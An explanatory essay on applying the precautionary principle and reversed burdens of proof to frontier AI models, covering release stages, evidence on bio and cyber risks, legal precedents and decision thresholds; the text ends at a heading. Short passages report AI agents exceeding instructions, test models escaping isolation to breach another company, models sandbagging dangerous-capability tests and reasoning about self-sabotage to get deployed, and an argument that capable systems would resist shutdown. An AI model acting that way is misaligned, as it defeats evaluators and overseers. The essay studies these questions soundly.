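# The precautionary principle and the reversed burden of proof in frontier AI regulation

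## Why frontier AI raises the question of precaution

The precautionary principle allows governments to restrict an activity that threatens serious harm before science has proved that the harm will occur. It developed in environmental and health law. In the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), it concerns the most capable general-purpose systems and is often paired with a reversed burden of proof. A developer would have to show that a system is acceptably safe before training or releasing it, instead of the government having to show that the system is dangerous. Supporters point to harms that might be very large and irreversible. Opponents answer that the risks are overstated and that restrictions could let China overtake the United States. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) includes both of these objections, along with the view of David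 Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, that companies should manage safety risks themselves.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The same model can write prose, repair computer code, answer chemistry questions and, with suitable software around it, carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers feed enormous amounts of data through a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units until the output improves. The model's abilities come from this training and are not programmed by hand. The connection strengths, which are billions or trillions of numbers, are called the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than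 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Laws often identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them, which a regulator can check before anyone knows what the model can do. This measure is becoming less reliable because, since early 2025, a growing share of improvement has come from refinement after the main training run and from extra computation during use. Two models with similar training runs can therefore differ a good deal in capability.

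### Stages of development and release

A company or a government can stop a frontier model at five points, the earliest being before training begins. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, moved the start of its next model's training from November 2026 to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The company wanted time to secure the weights and improve its work on alignment, which aims to make a model's behaviour match what people intend.

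The second point is during training. The main run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a second phase refines the raw model, so there are natural places to halt. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026 after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, 2026).

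The next stage is internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model inside the company before or without releasing it publicly. Outsiders see little of this stage. In late 2026, the Indian newspaper Business Standard relayed a report by the news site Axios that some unreleased models were far more capable than the public ones, and that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether the companies could release them safely. That report relies largely on unnamed sources, but harm can begin before release. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI broke out of their isolated environment and breached another company, Hugging Face. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also held a model back at this stage, limiting its use inside the company while staff strengthened monitoring and controls.

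Public release usually means that customers use the model through a website or a programming interface while the weights stay on the developer's computers. OpenAI did not publicly release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation. A company that regrets releasing a model can, if it kept the weights on its own computers, add filters, cut off abusive customers or withdraw the model. It cannot fully undo the release, because competitors may have used the model's outputs to train cheaper models of their own, a technique known as distillation, and they keep those models.

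The last point is the release of the weights, which no one can undo. Anyone can then download the files, run the model on private machines and alter it. Bengio and colleagues credit such open-weight models with real benefits for research and for groups with little money. They also note that the developer cannot recall the model, that users can remove the safeguards more easily, and that misuse happens where no one is monitoring. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month later, every copy already has it. A thief who published stolen weights would produce the same result, which is a reason to have secure storage in place before training starts.

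A regulator that blocks a model before training must rely on a forecast, because there is nothing to test yet and developers cannot always predict which abilities training will produce. If it waits until public release, it can examine the model, but the company has already spent its money and the model may already have done damage from inside the laboratory. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed compulsory risk assessments at the start of training, at the start of internal use and at launch.

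### The feared harms and the state of the evidence

Three harms dominate the debate. A frontier model might help people without expert training make a biological weapon. It might help criminals or hostile states by finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them. AI systems might also come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it, which the literature calls "loss of control". Each could be a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of harm on a very large scale. Statutes set their own thresholds, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

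The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) records many incidents of criminal misuse, rapid growth, and strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud. But most of this is ordinary crime committed with a new tool, and it does not show how likely a catastrophic attack is. Bengio and colleagues could not say whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

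The evidence that AI could help someone make biological weapons is indirect. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. But an attacker would also have to find equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand. An "uplift study" tests how much a model helps by comparing a group that uses it with a group that has only the internet. Because testing this on a real weapon would be illegal and dangerous, researchers use harmless stand-ins, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Earlier uplift studies found small effects or none, but they had few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers. A more recent study found that models without safeguards helped participants substantially.

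Loss of control is the least documented of the risks. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence up to December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities it would require. The Hugging Face breach came after that judgement. Bengio and colleagues also found that experts disagree widely: some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

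None of the worst outcomes feared from frontier AI has happened, so regulators can't estimate their likelihood from past cases, as an aviation authority can by counting crashes per million flights. There have been no AI-assisted pandemics, but a few years without one, using weaker models, are a poor guide to the risk from the next, stronger model. Regulators therefore have to rely on laboratory work, modelling and theoretical argument.

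Testing only partly fills the gap, and it can overstate or understate what a model can do. A model can score well on multiple-choice questions by finding shortcuts to the right answers. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities when researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions. Leading models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In one evaluation, o3's written reasoning included the line "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?" Whether or not a model has a motive, when testers find no danger, either the danger is absent or the test has missed it, and they cannot tell which from the score alone.

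Companies have already had to act on inconclusive test results. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 had not shown that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons. But Anthropic could not rule out that further testing would show this, so it added stronger safeguards when it released the model in 2025. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent because it lacked definitive evidence either way.

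The developer holds most of the information about a model, including what data went into it, what went wrong during training and how the internal tests turned out. It can keep much of this private, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security and trade secrets. In 2026 developers told a committee of the British Parliament that they would not release unsafe models. The committee's evidence, as summarised by SCL, the Society for Computers and Law, showed that companies apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their systems meet them. Outsiders who can see neither the thresholds nor the tests have little reason to rely on the developers' promise. Former employees also described contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that can discourage staff from raising concerns.

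### Two ways to be wrong

A government that must decide on evidence like this can err by allowing a system that turns out to be dangerous (wrongful approval) or by blocking or delaying one that would have been safe (wrongful refusal).

| Decision | The model is in fact dangerous | The model is in fact safe |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | **Wrongful approval.** People suffer the harm; if the weights are public, nobody can withdraw the model. | Correct approval. The benefits arrive at once. |
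| Refuse or delay | Correct refusal. The harm does not come from this model. | **Wrongful refusal.** Patients, workers and firms wait for benefits, or never get them. |

Given the same evidence, a regulator that demands stronger proof of safety will let fewer dangerous models through but delay more harmless ones. Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other, and only better evidence can reduce both.

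The errors also differ in how easily anyone notices them. A wrongful approval may harm identifiable people on a known date, while most victims of a wrongful refusal will never know that they would have recovered if a treatment had come sooner. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and that he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. This is a forecast about future systems by someone who runs a company that sells AI. The British committee used OECD productivity estimates to calculate that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Both forecasts cover AI as a whole. The cost of holding back one model for some months must be a fraction of the £400 billion, and probably a small one if other models can do most of the same work.

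Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related problem, which they call the "evidence dilemma", in which waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed, while acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. The second risk points to a possibility the table leaves out, that a refusal can give up benefits and still protect no one if the same danger arises in another way.

### An invented case

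Suppose that a company, Firm A, has trained a frontier model and wants to release it. Its tests do not settle whether the model would give a novice real help with biological weapons. Independent experts put the chance that release leads to catastrophe at anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. Delay would sacrifice medical and economic gains, and a rival is six months behind.

The highest expert estimate is fifty times the lowest, so the government faces what decision theorists call uncertainty, in which the possible outcomes are known but experts disagree about their probabilities. If the experts all said 1%, the government would instead face risk, in which the possible outcomes are known and their probabilities are agreed, as at a roulette table.

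A short calculation shows why the distinction matters. Let *B* be the value of releasing now instead of later, *L* the loss if catastrophe follows, and *p* the probability that it does. Assume for the moment that refusing release removes the danger. Release then has the higher expected value when the expected loss, *p* × *L*, is smaller than *B*, which means *p* must be below *B*/*L*. If the loss would be a hundred times the benefit, the break-even probability is 1%. At 0.1%, the expected loss is a tenth of the benefit and release looks easy to justify, but at 5% the expected loss is five times the benefit.

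Averaging the experts' estimates makes the decision depend on a technical choice about which average to use. The ordinary mean of the two extremes is 2.55%, which favours refusal. The geometric mean (the square root of their product), a common choice for numbers that differ by large factors, is about 0.7%, which favours release. The values of *B* and *L* are also guesses.

The value of *p* is also not fixed. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends on the safeguards developers build and how they test them, so it is not like a throw of dice with set odds. Firm A might lower its own *p* with three months of work on filters, or by offering the model through an interface without releasing the weights. It might also use the model internally throughout those three months, which a ban on public release would not prevent.

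Refusal may not remove the danger, because Firm A has a rival. Six months is, if anything, a long lead. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's description of the American frontier companies as "rarely more than a few months apart". If the refusal binds only Firm A, the rival may release an equally dangerous model half a year later, and the public will have gained six months of protection to Firm A's disadvantage. Those months could still be valuable if someone uses them to improve the tests or the defences. If the rule binds both companies, the remaining problem is developers beyond the government's reach.

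A firm may be unable to prove that its AI model is safe, while the government is unable to prove that the model is dangerous. This raises the question of who should have to show what, to whom, and what happens if nobody can.

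## Weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle takes its name from the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly "the principle of care in advance". In the 1970s, faced with dying forests and a polluted sea, West German lawmakers restricted substances they suspected of causing the damage, although the evidence was still inconclusive. In *Is There a Precautionary Principle?*, the legal scholar Stone (2001) doubts that the idea was new. He argues that law had long demanded care in advance, and that regulators commonly banned food ingredients above levels set by animal tests without considering costs and benefits. In the 1980s, however, states began to write the idea into treaties. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) identifies the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer as the first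 international text to mention it explicitly.

Two later formulations dominate the debate. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, which governments adopted in 1992, describes a "precautionary approach". In January 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and wrote a more demanding statement.

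### The wording of Rio and Wingspread

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reproduces both Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration and the Wingspread statement. Under Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The Wingspread group omitted "serious or irreversible" and wrote that "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established some of the causal links. It also placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity rather than on the public, so the proposer loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

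The philosopher Neil Manson found three parts in every version of the principle. A damage condition describes the kind of harm that matters, a knowledge condition sets how much anyone must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and a remedy prescribes the response. Another philosopher, Per Sandin, used four dimensions: threat, uncertainty, action and command. The first three roughly match Manson's parts. Command is how binding the rule is, which often depends on whether the drafters wrote "may", "should" or "must".

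| Part | Rio (1992) | Wingspread (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat (damage condition) | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Harm to human health or the environment |
| Uncertainty (knowledge condition) | Anything short of full scientific certainty | Some causal links not fully established |
| Action (remedy) | Cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures, after a look at all alternatives, "including no action" |
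| Command | Uncertainty is no reason for delay | Measures should follow |
| Burden of proof | No rule | On the proponent |

Drafters can make each part of the principle stronger or weaker. A law on frontier models might apply to any injury or only to events that kill more than 50 people. It might require a published experiment before officials act, or accept a reasoned warning. The remedy could range from a duty to report test results to a ban on training.

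"Weak" and "strong" are therefore the ends of a range. Weak precaution, which is close to Rio, is the view that lack of full scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to postpone protective measures. Strong precaution, which is close to Wingspread, is the view that an activity with a credible threat of serious harm must be restricted until its proponent shows that it is acceptably safe. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar place a moderate group between the two, the most common in legal texts, in which a possible severe harm is a reason for precautions but not a decisive one. They describe strong versions as calling for measures whatever the cost. That is stricter than the Wingspread text, which does not mention cost and calls for an examination of alternatives.

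Even a range from weak to strong is a simplification, because a rule can be strong in one part and weak in another. A law might require a government to ban a model, with no exceptions, but only after an experiment has shown that the model helps novices make a weapon. Its command and remedy would be as strong as possible, but its knowledge condition would be so strict that Firm A, whose tests were inconclusive, could release its model. A milder law that only allowed a three-month delay on plausible evidence would protect the public better in this case.

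### Permission, duty and burden

A precautionary rule may permit a government to act without certainty, require it to act, or make the developer prove safety. A rule can contain one of these without the others, though people often treat them together.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health permits, but does not require, countries to adopt provisional measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient. A formulation that UNESCO's ethics commission published in 2005 goes further and creates a duty to act. When human activities may lead to morally unacceptable harm that is "scientifically plausible but uncertain", actions "shall be taken to avoid or diminish that harm". It contains no rule on who must prove what. A rule can also assign the burden of proof without creating a duty to act. For example, a regulator may be free to decide whether to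 investigate a product, but once it does, the maker must produce the evidence of safety.

Critics of precaution in AI sometimes move from one of these versions to another without arguing for the step. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defines the principle as the view that under uncertainty a cautious approach is "justified", and adds in the same sentence that this "necessitates strictly regulating the technology's release". Its example of this approach is American drug approval, where the company must show that its product is acceptably safe. But a government may have good grounds to delay a model and still decide not to, perhaps because a rival will soon release something similar. If it does delay the model, it may carry the burden of proof itself.

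### The European Commission's limits

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out how European Union (EU) institutions should use the principle. EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, describes the typical case, in which authorities may stop a product's distribution or order its withdrawal when scientific data do not allow a complete evaluation of the risk. Trading partners suspected that the EU would use such powers to keep out foreign goods, and the Commission presented its guidelines partly as a guard against "a disguised form of protectionism".

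Most of the limits concern the measure itself. It must be proportionate to the authorities' chosen level of protection, which usually rules out aiming for zero risk. It must treat comparable cases alike and be consistent with measures already taken in similar fields where the science is more complete. Officials must examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, including non-monetary factors such as whether the measure would work and whether the public would accept it. They must also review the measure as new data arrive.

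A review accomplishes little if nobody does the missing research in the meantime. The Commission therefore allowed a measure to specify who must produce the evidence, which may be the company that wants to sell the product. This is only an option for particular cases, so the Communication is much weaker than Wingspread's general rule.

### What each version means for Firm A

Suppose that Firm A's government adopts these versions one at a time, and extends the environmental ones to cover AI.

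Under Rio, officials may not approve the model merely because nobody has proved that it helps novices. They may still approve it for other reasons, such as a judgment that the medical benefits outweigh the danger or an expectation that the rival will release an equivalent in six months. Rio comes closest to requiring protection when the protective measure has few drawbacks. If that is true of keeping the weights private, officials may not use uncertainty as a reason to delay it.

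Under the Commission's version, officials could delay release for three months while Firm A builds filters, and make the company pay for a new uplift study. They would have to weigh what patients lose in those months, apply the same rule to the rival, and reconsider the delay when the study's results come in. An open-ended ban on Firm A alone would fail the requirements of review and equal treatment.

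UNESCO's wording requires the government to act but does not require Firm A to prove anything. A pandemic that kills people who never agreed to run the risk is clearly a morally unacceptable harm, so the government could not allow unrestricted release. But the duty is to avoid *or diminish* the harm, and officials could meet it with filters, monitoring and release through an interface.

The Wingspread statement changes the default, so that precautions should follow and Firm A has to make the case for safety. Whether it can do so depends on how low the chance of catastrophe must be, which the Wingspread group did not specify. If Firm A must show that the chance is below 1%, it fails, because expert estimates run from 0.1% to 5% and nobody can say which is right. If the threshold were 10%, Firm A would pass even on the most pessimistic expert's estimate.

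The World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1982, is stricter than any of these. Under the Charter, an activity should not proceed unless people fully understand its potential adverse effects. That forbids Firm A from releasing its model and, on a natural reading, from using it internally. More testing would not help, since no amount of testing gives full understanding. Stone points out that the Charter taken literally amounts to "Don't do anything," because no other activity can meet this standard either.

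### When is an unprecedented threat credible?

Any workable version of the principle needs a way to tell credible threats from imaginary ones. The philosopher David Resnik, whose account the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, looks for scientific arguments that make a threat plausible. A hypothesis is more plausible if it fits with what scientists already know, explains the observations, resembles known cases and is precise. Resnik distinguishes plausibility from probability, so a threat can be plausible even if it is almost certain never to happen.

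Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), three law professors in Hong Kong, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that alarm among many leading AI experts is enough for the precautionary principle to apply to the threat of human extinction. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers said AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey is evidence that informed people take the possibility seriously. But researchers could agree with that statement while thinking such a catastrophe very unlikely, and the survey result doesn't show their reasons.

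Breaking a threat into steps and asking which steps anyone has observed is more informative. For Firm A's model to contribute to an attack, the model would have to supply useful information, a novice would have to be able to apply it, and the novice would have to obtain materials, make the agent and release it. Tests on virology problems bear on the first step, and uplift studies bear on the second. Nobody has observed the whole sequence, but each step is of a familiar kind. Experts can describe what would happen and disagree mainly about how likely it is.

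Concern about loss of control relies more heavily on theory. Druzin and colleagues present the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a highly capable system with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, since both would help it reach that goal. The Hugging Face breach, in which models left their isolated environment, provides limited supporting evidence. The later steps, in which a system permanently evades human control, remain conjecture. Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists disagree about whether this threat exists.

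A harm that nobody has observed can still follow from things that people have observed, so the technology industry group Chamber of Progress went too far when it complained that a frontier model bill California considered in 2024 would force developers into "speculative fiction". The complaint has more force against a theory that fits any result. Druzin and colleagues also suggest that a superintelligent system might hide its existence. That is possible, but if bad behaviour confirms the danger and good behaviour is consistent with a hidden danger, no behavioural test could reduce the concern, and a review of the kind the Commission requires could never justify relaxing a restriction. Someone who wants a restriction ought to be able to name a finding that would weaken the case for it. For Firm A, an obvious example is a large uplift study in which novices with the model do no better than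 novices without it.

The strength of evidence required should also depend on the remedy. Some philosophers hold that when a plausible harm is vast enough, its probability hardly matters. Combined with Resnik's undemanding test, that view would let a nearly impossible catastrophe justify a very costly ban. The economist Alan Randall avoids this by linking the evidence, the threat and the remedy. If the evidence for a threat is stronger than *E* and the threat is more serious than *T*, he argues, then the response should be more potent than *R*. He also wants remedies that produce information while they protect, and accepts weaker evidence for a remedy that is likely to do so. A three-month hold with an uplift study is one such remedy. The government would learn very little from a permanent ban, which would need much stronger evidence.

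### The principle in international law

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal obligation to regulate AI's threat to human survival, although no treaty addresses that threat directly. Their argument depends on precaution being a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment. As evidence, they cite its use in agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. They acknowledge that this status is contested. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle, and at least one specialist confines it to environmental matters.

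Lawyers also disagree about what the principle does. On the stronger reading, it obliges states to act. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states sponsoring seabed mining must take all appropriate measures to prevent damage, even where the evidence is insufficient, if there are "plausible indications of potential risks". On the weaker reading, precaution only justifies measures that a state has chosen to take. This is still useful in trade disputes, where rulings on asbestos and on hormones in beef allow governments to rely in good faith on a minority scientific view from qualified and respected sources. If another country challenged a restriction on Firm A's model as a trade barrier, the split among experts would not by itself defeat the government's defence.

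Reversing the burden of proof has the least legal support. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to treat precaution as reversing the burden. Druzin and colleagues favour the reversal but concede that it lacks sufficient international backing. They borrow an argument from a dissenting judge in an earlier case on nuclear tests, that the party creating a danger often holds most of the information about it, and this describes AI developers well. But they also propose that no AI product should reach the market until its potential adverse effects are "fully understood", which is the World Charter's standard and is open to Stone's objection.

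The article also relies on the human right to life. The United Nations Human Rights Committee holds that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody has died yet. It has considered dangers from rising seas that were ten to fifteen years away. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate dangerous activities such as waste sites and reservoirs. These duties fall on states, which must supervise private companies.

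The extension to AI relies on a loose analogy. The Committee's explicit endorsement of precaution concerns environmental harm, and the European Court has required a "real and immediate risk" when considering threats to particular individuals. Engineers also understand how a reservoir fails, whereas researchers dispute whether a model could escape human control at all. Even if the argument succeeds, states would keep wide discretion over the means, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation open. A government with no system for assessing models like Firm A's might then be in breach, but one that assessed the model carefully and allowed it would have a good defence.

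### Are weak versions trivial?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of strong precaution, regards weak versions as harmless truisms that everyone already follows. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon objects that if a principle only permits precautions, a government could comply without ever taking any. Stone calls the Rio Declaration's wording a "triple negative" and full certainty "a bit of a red herring", because hardly anyone argues for doing nothing until science is certain. People instead disagree about how much to do, given what they know about the science and the costs, and the Rio Declaration offers no help with that question.

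Stone is right that Rio does not specify how long a government should delay Firm A, but not everyone already follows the weak principle. Opponents of regulation have repeatedly argued for waiting because proof was lacking, including in the early climate negotiations. Vanuatu's ambassador replied in 1991, on behalf of states that rising seas might submerge: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." On AI, the law professor John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, would likewise postpone regulation of existential threats until regulators "would enjoy greater knowledge". He also argues that AI's benefits are substantial and that regulation would hold them back. The weak principle does not answer his argument about benefits, but it rules out ignorance as a sufficient reason to wait.

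According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Steel finds a second use for the weak principle, as a constraint on how governments decide. If an agency acts only on a calculation of expected costs and benefits, it cannot decide without reliable probabilities, and the activity continues by default. The weak principle forbids that default when the threat is serious, so the agency has to find a method that works without agreed probabilities. For Firm A, the expected-value calculation favoured release or refusal depending on which average of the experts' estimates one used, and under the weak principle officials could not postpone the decision until the experts agreed. Firm A's supporters would have to argue that the medical gains justify the risk or that the rival makes delay pointless, rather than just point out that nobody has proved the danger, and officials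 could ask for evidence of both claims.

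## Burden of proof and standard of proof

Under the weak precautionary principle, a government must not delay action merely because the danger is unproven. It still needs a rule for deciding cases in which the evidence remains inconclusive, and courts have long had such rules.

The term "burden of proof" covers two burdens. A party with the burden of production must offer some evidence before a court will consider its claim, and it loses if it offers none. A party with the burden of persuasion loses if the court has heard all the evidence and still can't decide. The two burdens can fall on different sides. In many jurisdictions, a defendant who claims self-defence must produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove the claim.

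The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the party bearing the burden of proof to succeed. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A rule must also specify the level of safety to be proved, such as a chance of catastrophe below 10% or below 1%.

These choices interact, as four possible rules for Firm A illustrate, given the experts' estimates of 0.1% to 5%.

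| Who has the burden | What that party must show | Result for Firm A |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | The chance is more likely than not below 10% | Release |
| Firm A | The chance is more likely than not below 1% | No release |
| Government | The chance is more likely than not above 1% | Release |
| Government | At least one well-qualified expert puts the chance above 1% | No release |

Because the experts disagree, the government can't prove that the chance is more likely than not above 1%, and Firm A can't prove that it is more likely than not below 1%, so whoever has the burden loses. But Firm A can release its model under a reversed burden if the law requires only a chance below 10%. It can't release the model under an ordinary burden if the law requires a high level of safety and lets the government meet its burden with one expert's opinion. Knowing that a law reverses the burden is therefore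 not enough to tell whether the law is strict.

### The Benzene decision

The best-known American ruling on who must prove what about an uncertain hazard concerns benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had no direct evidence that 10 parts per million caused leukaemia. Its policy for any substance that causes cancer was to presume that no exposure is safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as was feasible for industry. When it proposed the new limit, OSHA asked for comments on whether 1 part per million was feasible, but not on whether 10 was dangerous.

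The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the limit in 1980. Four justices held that OSHA first had to find that workplaces posed a significant risk, and that its policy had unlawfully shifted this responsibility to industry. Three of the four added that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million presented such a risk. A fifth justice voted against the limit because he thought Congress had given the agency too much legislative power, and the other four dissented. Only three justices therefore supported the statement about the burden of persuasion, though people often attribute it to the whole Court, and they were interpreting a single statute. The same opinion noted that Congress had made industry prove safety in some other laws on toxic substances, so it would not stop Congress from doing the same for frontier models.

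The three justices required OSHA to show only that a significant *risk* was likely, and a risk can be significant even if harm is improbable. They wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of death from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance from breathing petrol vapour significant. OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty, and it could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Under a similar rule, the government would have to show only that the chance of Firm A's model causing a catastrophe probably exceeds some level that counts as significant, which might be 1% or much less.

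OSHA might have won even with its opponents' figures. An industry witness testified that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths among about 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year career, that comes to roughly 1 in 2,000 for each worker, about half the risk in the petrol example. OSHA rejected the estimate but did not make its own finding of significant risk. The justices gave no opinion on whether the evidence could have supported such a finding.

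The requirement affected later cases where the evidence was thin. According to a court filing by the U.S. Department of Justice, the Secretary of Labor decided in 1985 that there was insufficient evidence that dust in cottonseed oil mills posed a significant risk that lower exposure limits would substantially reduce. The Secretary reached this finding although all the medical experts agreed that the dust had some biological effect, similar to that of the dust in cotton textile mills. The experts had unanimously recommended medical surveillance of the workers, partly to collect the missing evidence. The Benzene opinion allowed for this, since it let OSHA require monitoring and medical tests at exposures below the legal limit.

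### American drug approval

American drug law places both burdens on the company. Under *New drugs*, the section of the US Code that governs approval, nobody may sell a new drug across state lines until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. The applicant must submit full reports of the investigations into whether the drug is safe and effective. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) lists insufficient information about safety as a ground for refusal, so the FDA can reject a drug without showing that it is harmful.

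Until the present system began in 1962, the FDA judged new drugs on safety alone. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc* (1973) describes how the change affected a drug called Lutrexin. Under the old law, the FDA told the drug's maker that its studies were too poorly controlled to justify its claims of effectiveness, but let the drug onto the market anyway. Under the new law, the company had to show that the drug worked. An expert panel reported that the company had not done so, and the FDA gave notice that it would withdraw approval. In another Supreme Court case, a company selling products that contained citrus bioflavonoid, a plant compound, submitted no adequate and well-controlled studies, and the FDA withdrew its approvals. That company failed to meet the burden of production, whereas Lutrexin's maker produced evidence but failed to persuade.

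The standard of proof for effectiveness is "substantial evidence". The statutory definition, quoted in *Pfizer Inc v. Richardson*, requires adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which those experts "could fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug will have its claimed effect. This sets a strict requirement for the kind of evidence, but does not require all the experts to agree. If a law applied the same standard to the safety of frontier models, Firm A would need something like a controlled uplift study rather than informal testing. If the study supported its safety claim, Firm A might meet the standard even if some qualified experts remained unconvinced.

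### The EU chemicals regulation

The EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), treats the two burdens separately. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year generally has to register it and submit data on its properties, with more data required for larger quantities. This rule appears under the heading "No data, no market" and creates only a burden of production. The company can sell the substance once the European Chemicals Agency has checked that the file is complete, even if the agency has not judged the substance safe.

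If the authorities want to restrict a substance, they must show that it poses an unacceptable risk, so the burden of persuasion stays with them. But once the EU has placed substances of very high concern, such as some carcinogens, on a special list, companies need an authorisation to use them after a set date. An applicant must show either that it adequately controls the risk, or that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

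A law on frontier models could follow the same pattern. Developers would submit test results for every model trained with more than a set amount of computation, but they would have to persuade a regulator that release was acceptable only if the model showed specified dangerous abilities. Firm A's burden would depend largely on whether the law put models with inconclusive test results in the stricter category.

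### How sure should a regulator be?

The appropriate threshold depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *A* the cost of a wrongful approval and *R* the cost of a wrongful refusal. Approval is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is *p* × *A*. Refusal is a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *R*. Approval has the lower expected cost when *p* × *A* is less than (1 − *p*) × *R*. Rearranging this gives the rule to approve only if

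*p* < *R* / (*R* + *A*).

This agrees with the break-even probability for Firm A's release, *B*/*L*, where *B* is the benefit of releasing now and *L* is the loss from a catastrophe. A wrongful refusal forfeits the benefit, so *R* = *B*. A wrongful approval causes the loss but still brings the benefit, so *A* = *L* − *B*. Therefore, *R* + *A* = *L*.

If refusing a safe model would cost $10 billion and approving a dangerous one would cost $1 trillion, the regulator should refuse any model whose probability of being dangerous is above 10/1,010, or about 0.99%. It should therefore refuse a model that it considers 98% likely to be safe. If the two mistakes were equally costly, the threshold would be 50%, the civil courts' standard of "more likely than not". A regulator that has to prove danger to that standard before it can act in effect treats wrongful refusal and wrongful approval as equally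 bad.

How much a test result changes *p* depends on how often dangerous models pass the test. Suppose the regulator's prior (the probability of danger it assigns before seeing the result) is 3%, and safe models pass 95% of the time. Out of 10,000 such models, 9,700 are safe, and 9,215 of those pass. If dangerous models pass 40% of the time, 120 of the 300 dangerous models also pass, so about 1.3% of the models that pass (120 out of 9,335) are dangerous. That is above the threshold, so the regulator should refuse a model even if it passes. If dangerous models pass only 20% of the time, 60 of them pass, the share falls to about 0.65%, and the regulator should approve a model that passes.

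The decision changes when about 31% of dangerous models pass the test. A developer who reports only that its model passed therefore omits the most important number, the share of dangerous models that pass. This share is hard to estimate for frontier models because testers have no set of models that they know can help with a biological attack. They could train a model to hide a harmless ability and measure how often their tests reveal it, but a dangerous ability might be easier or harder to detect.

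### Fitting the standard to the stakes in drug trials

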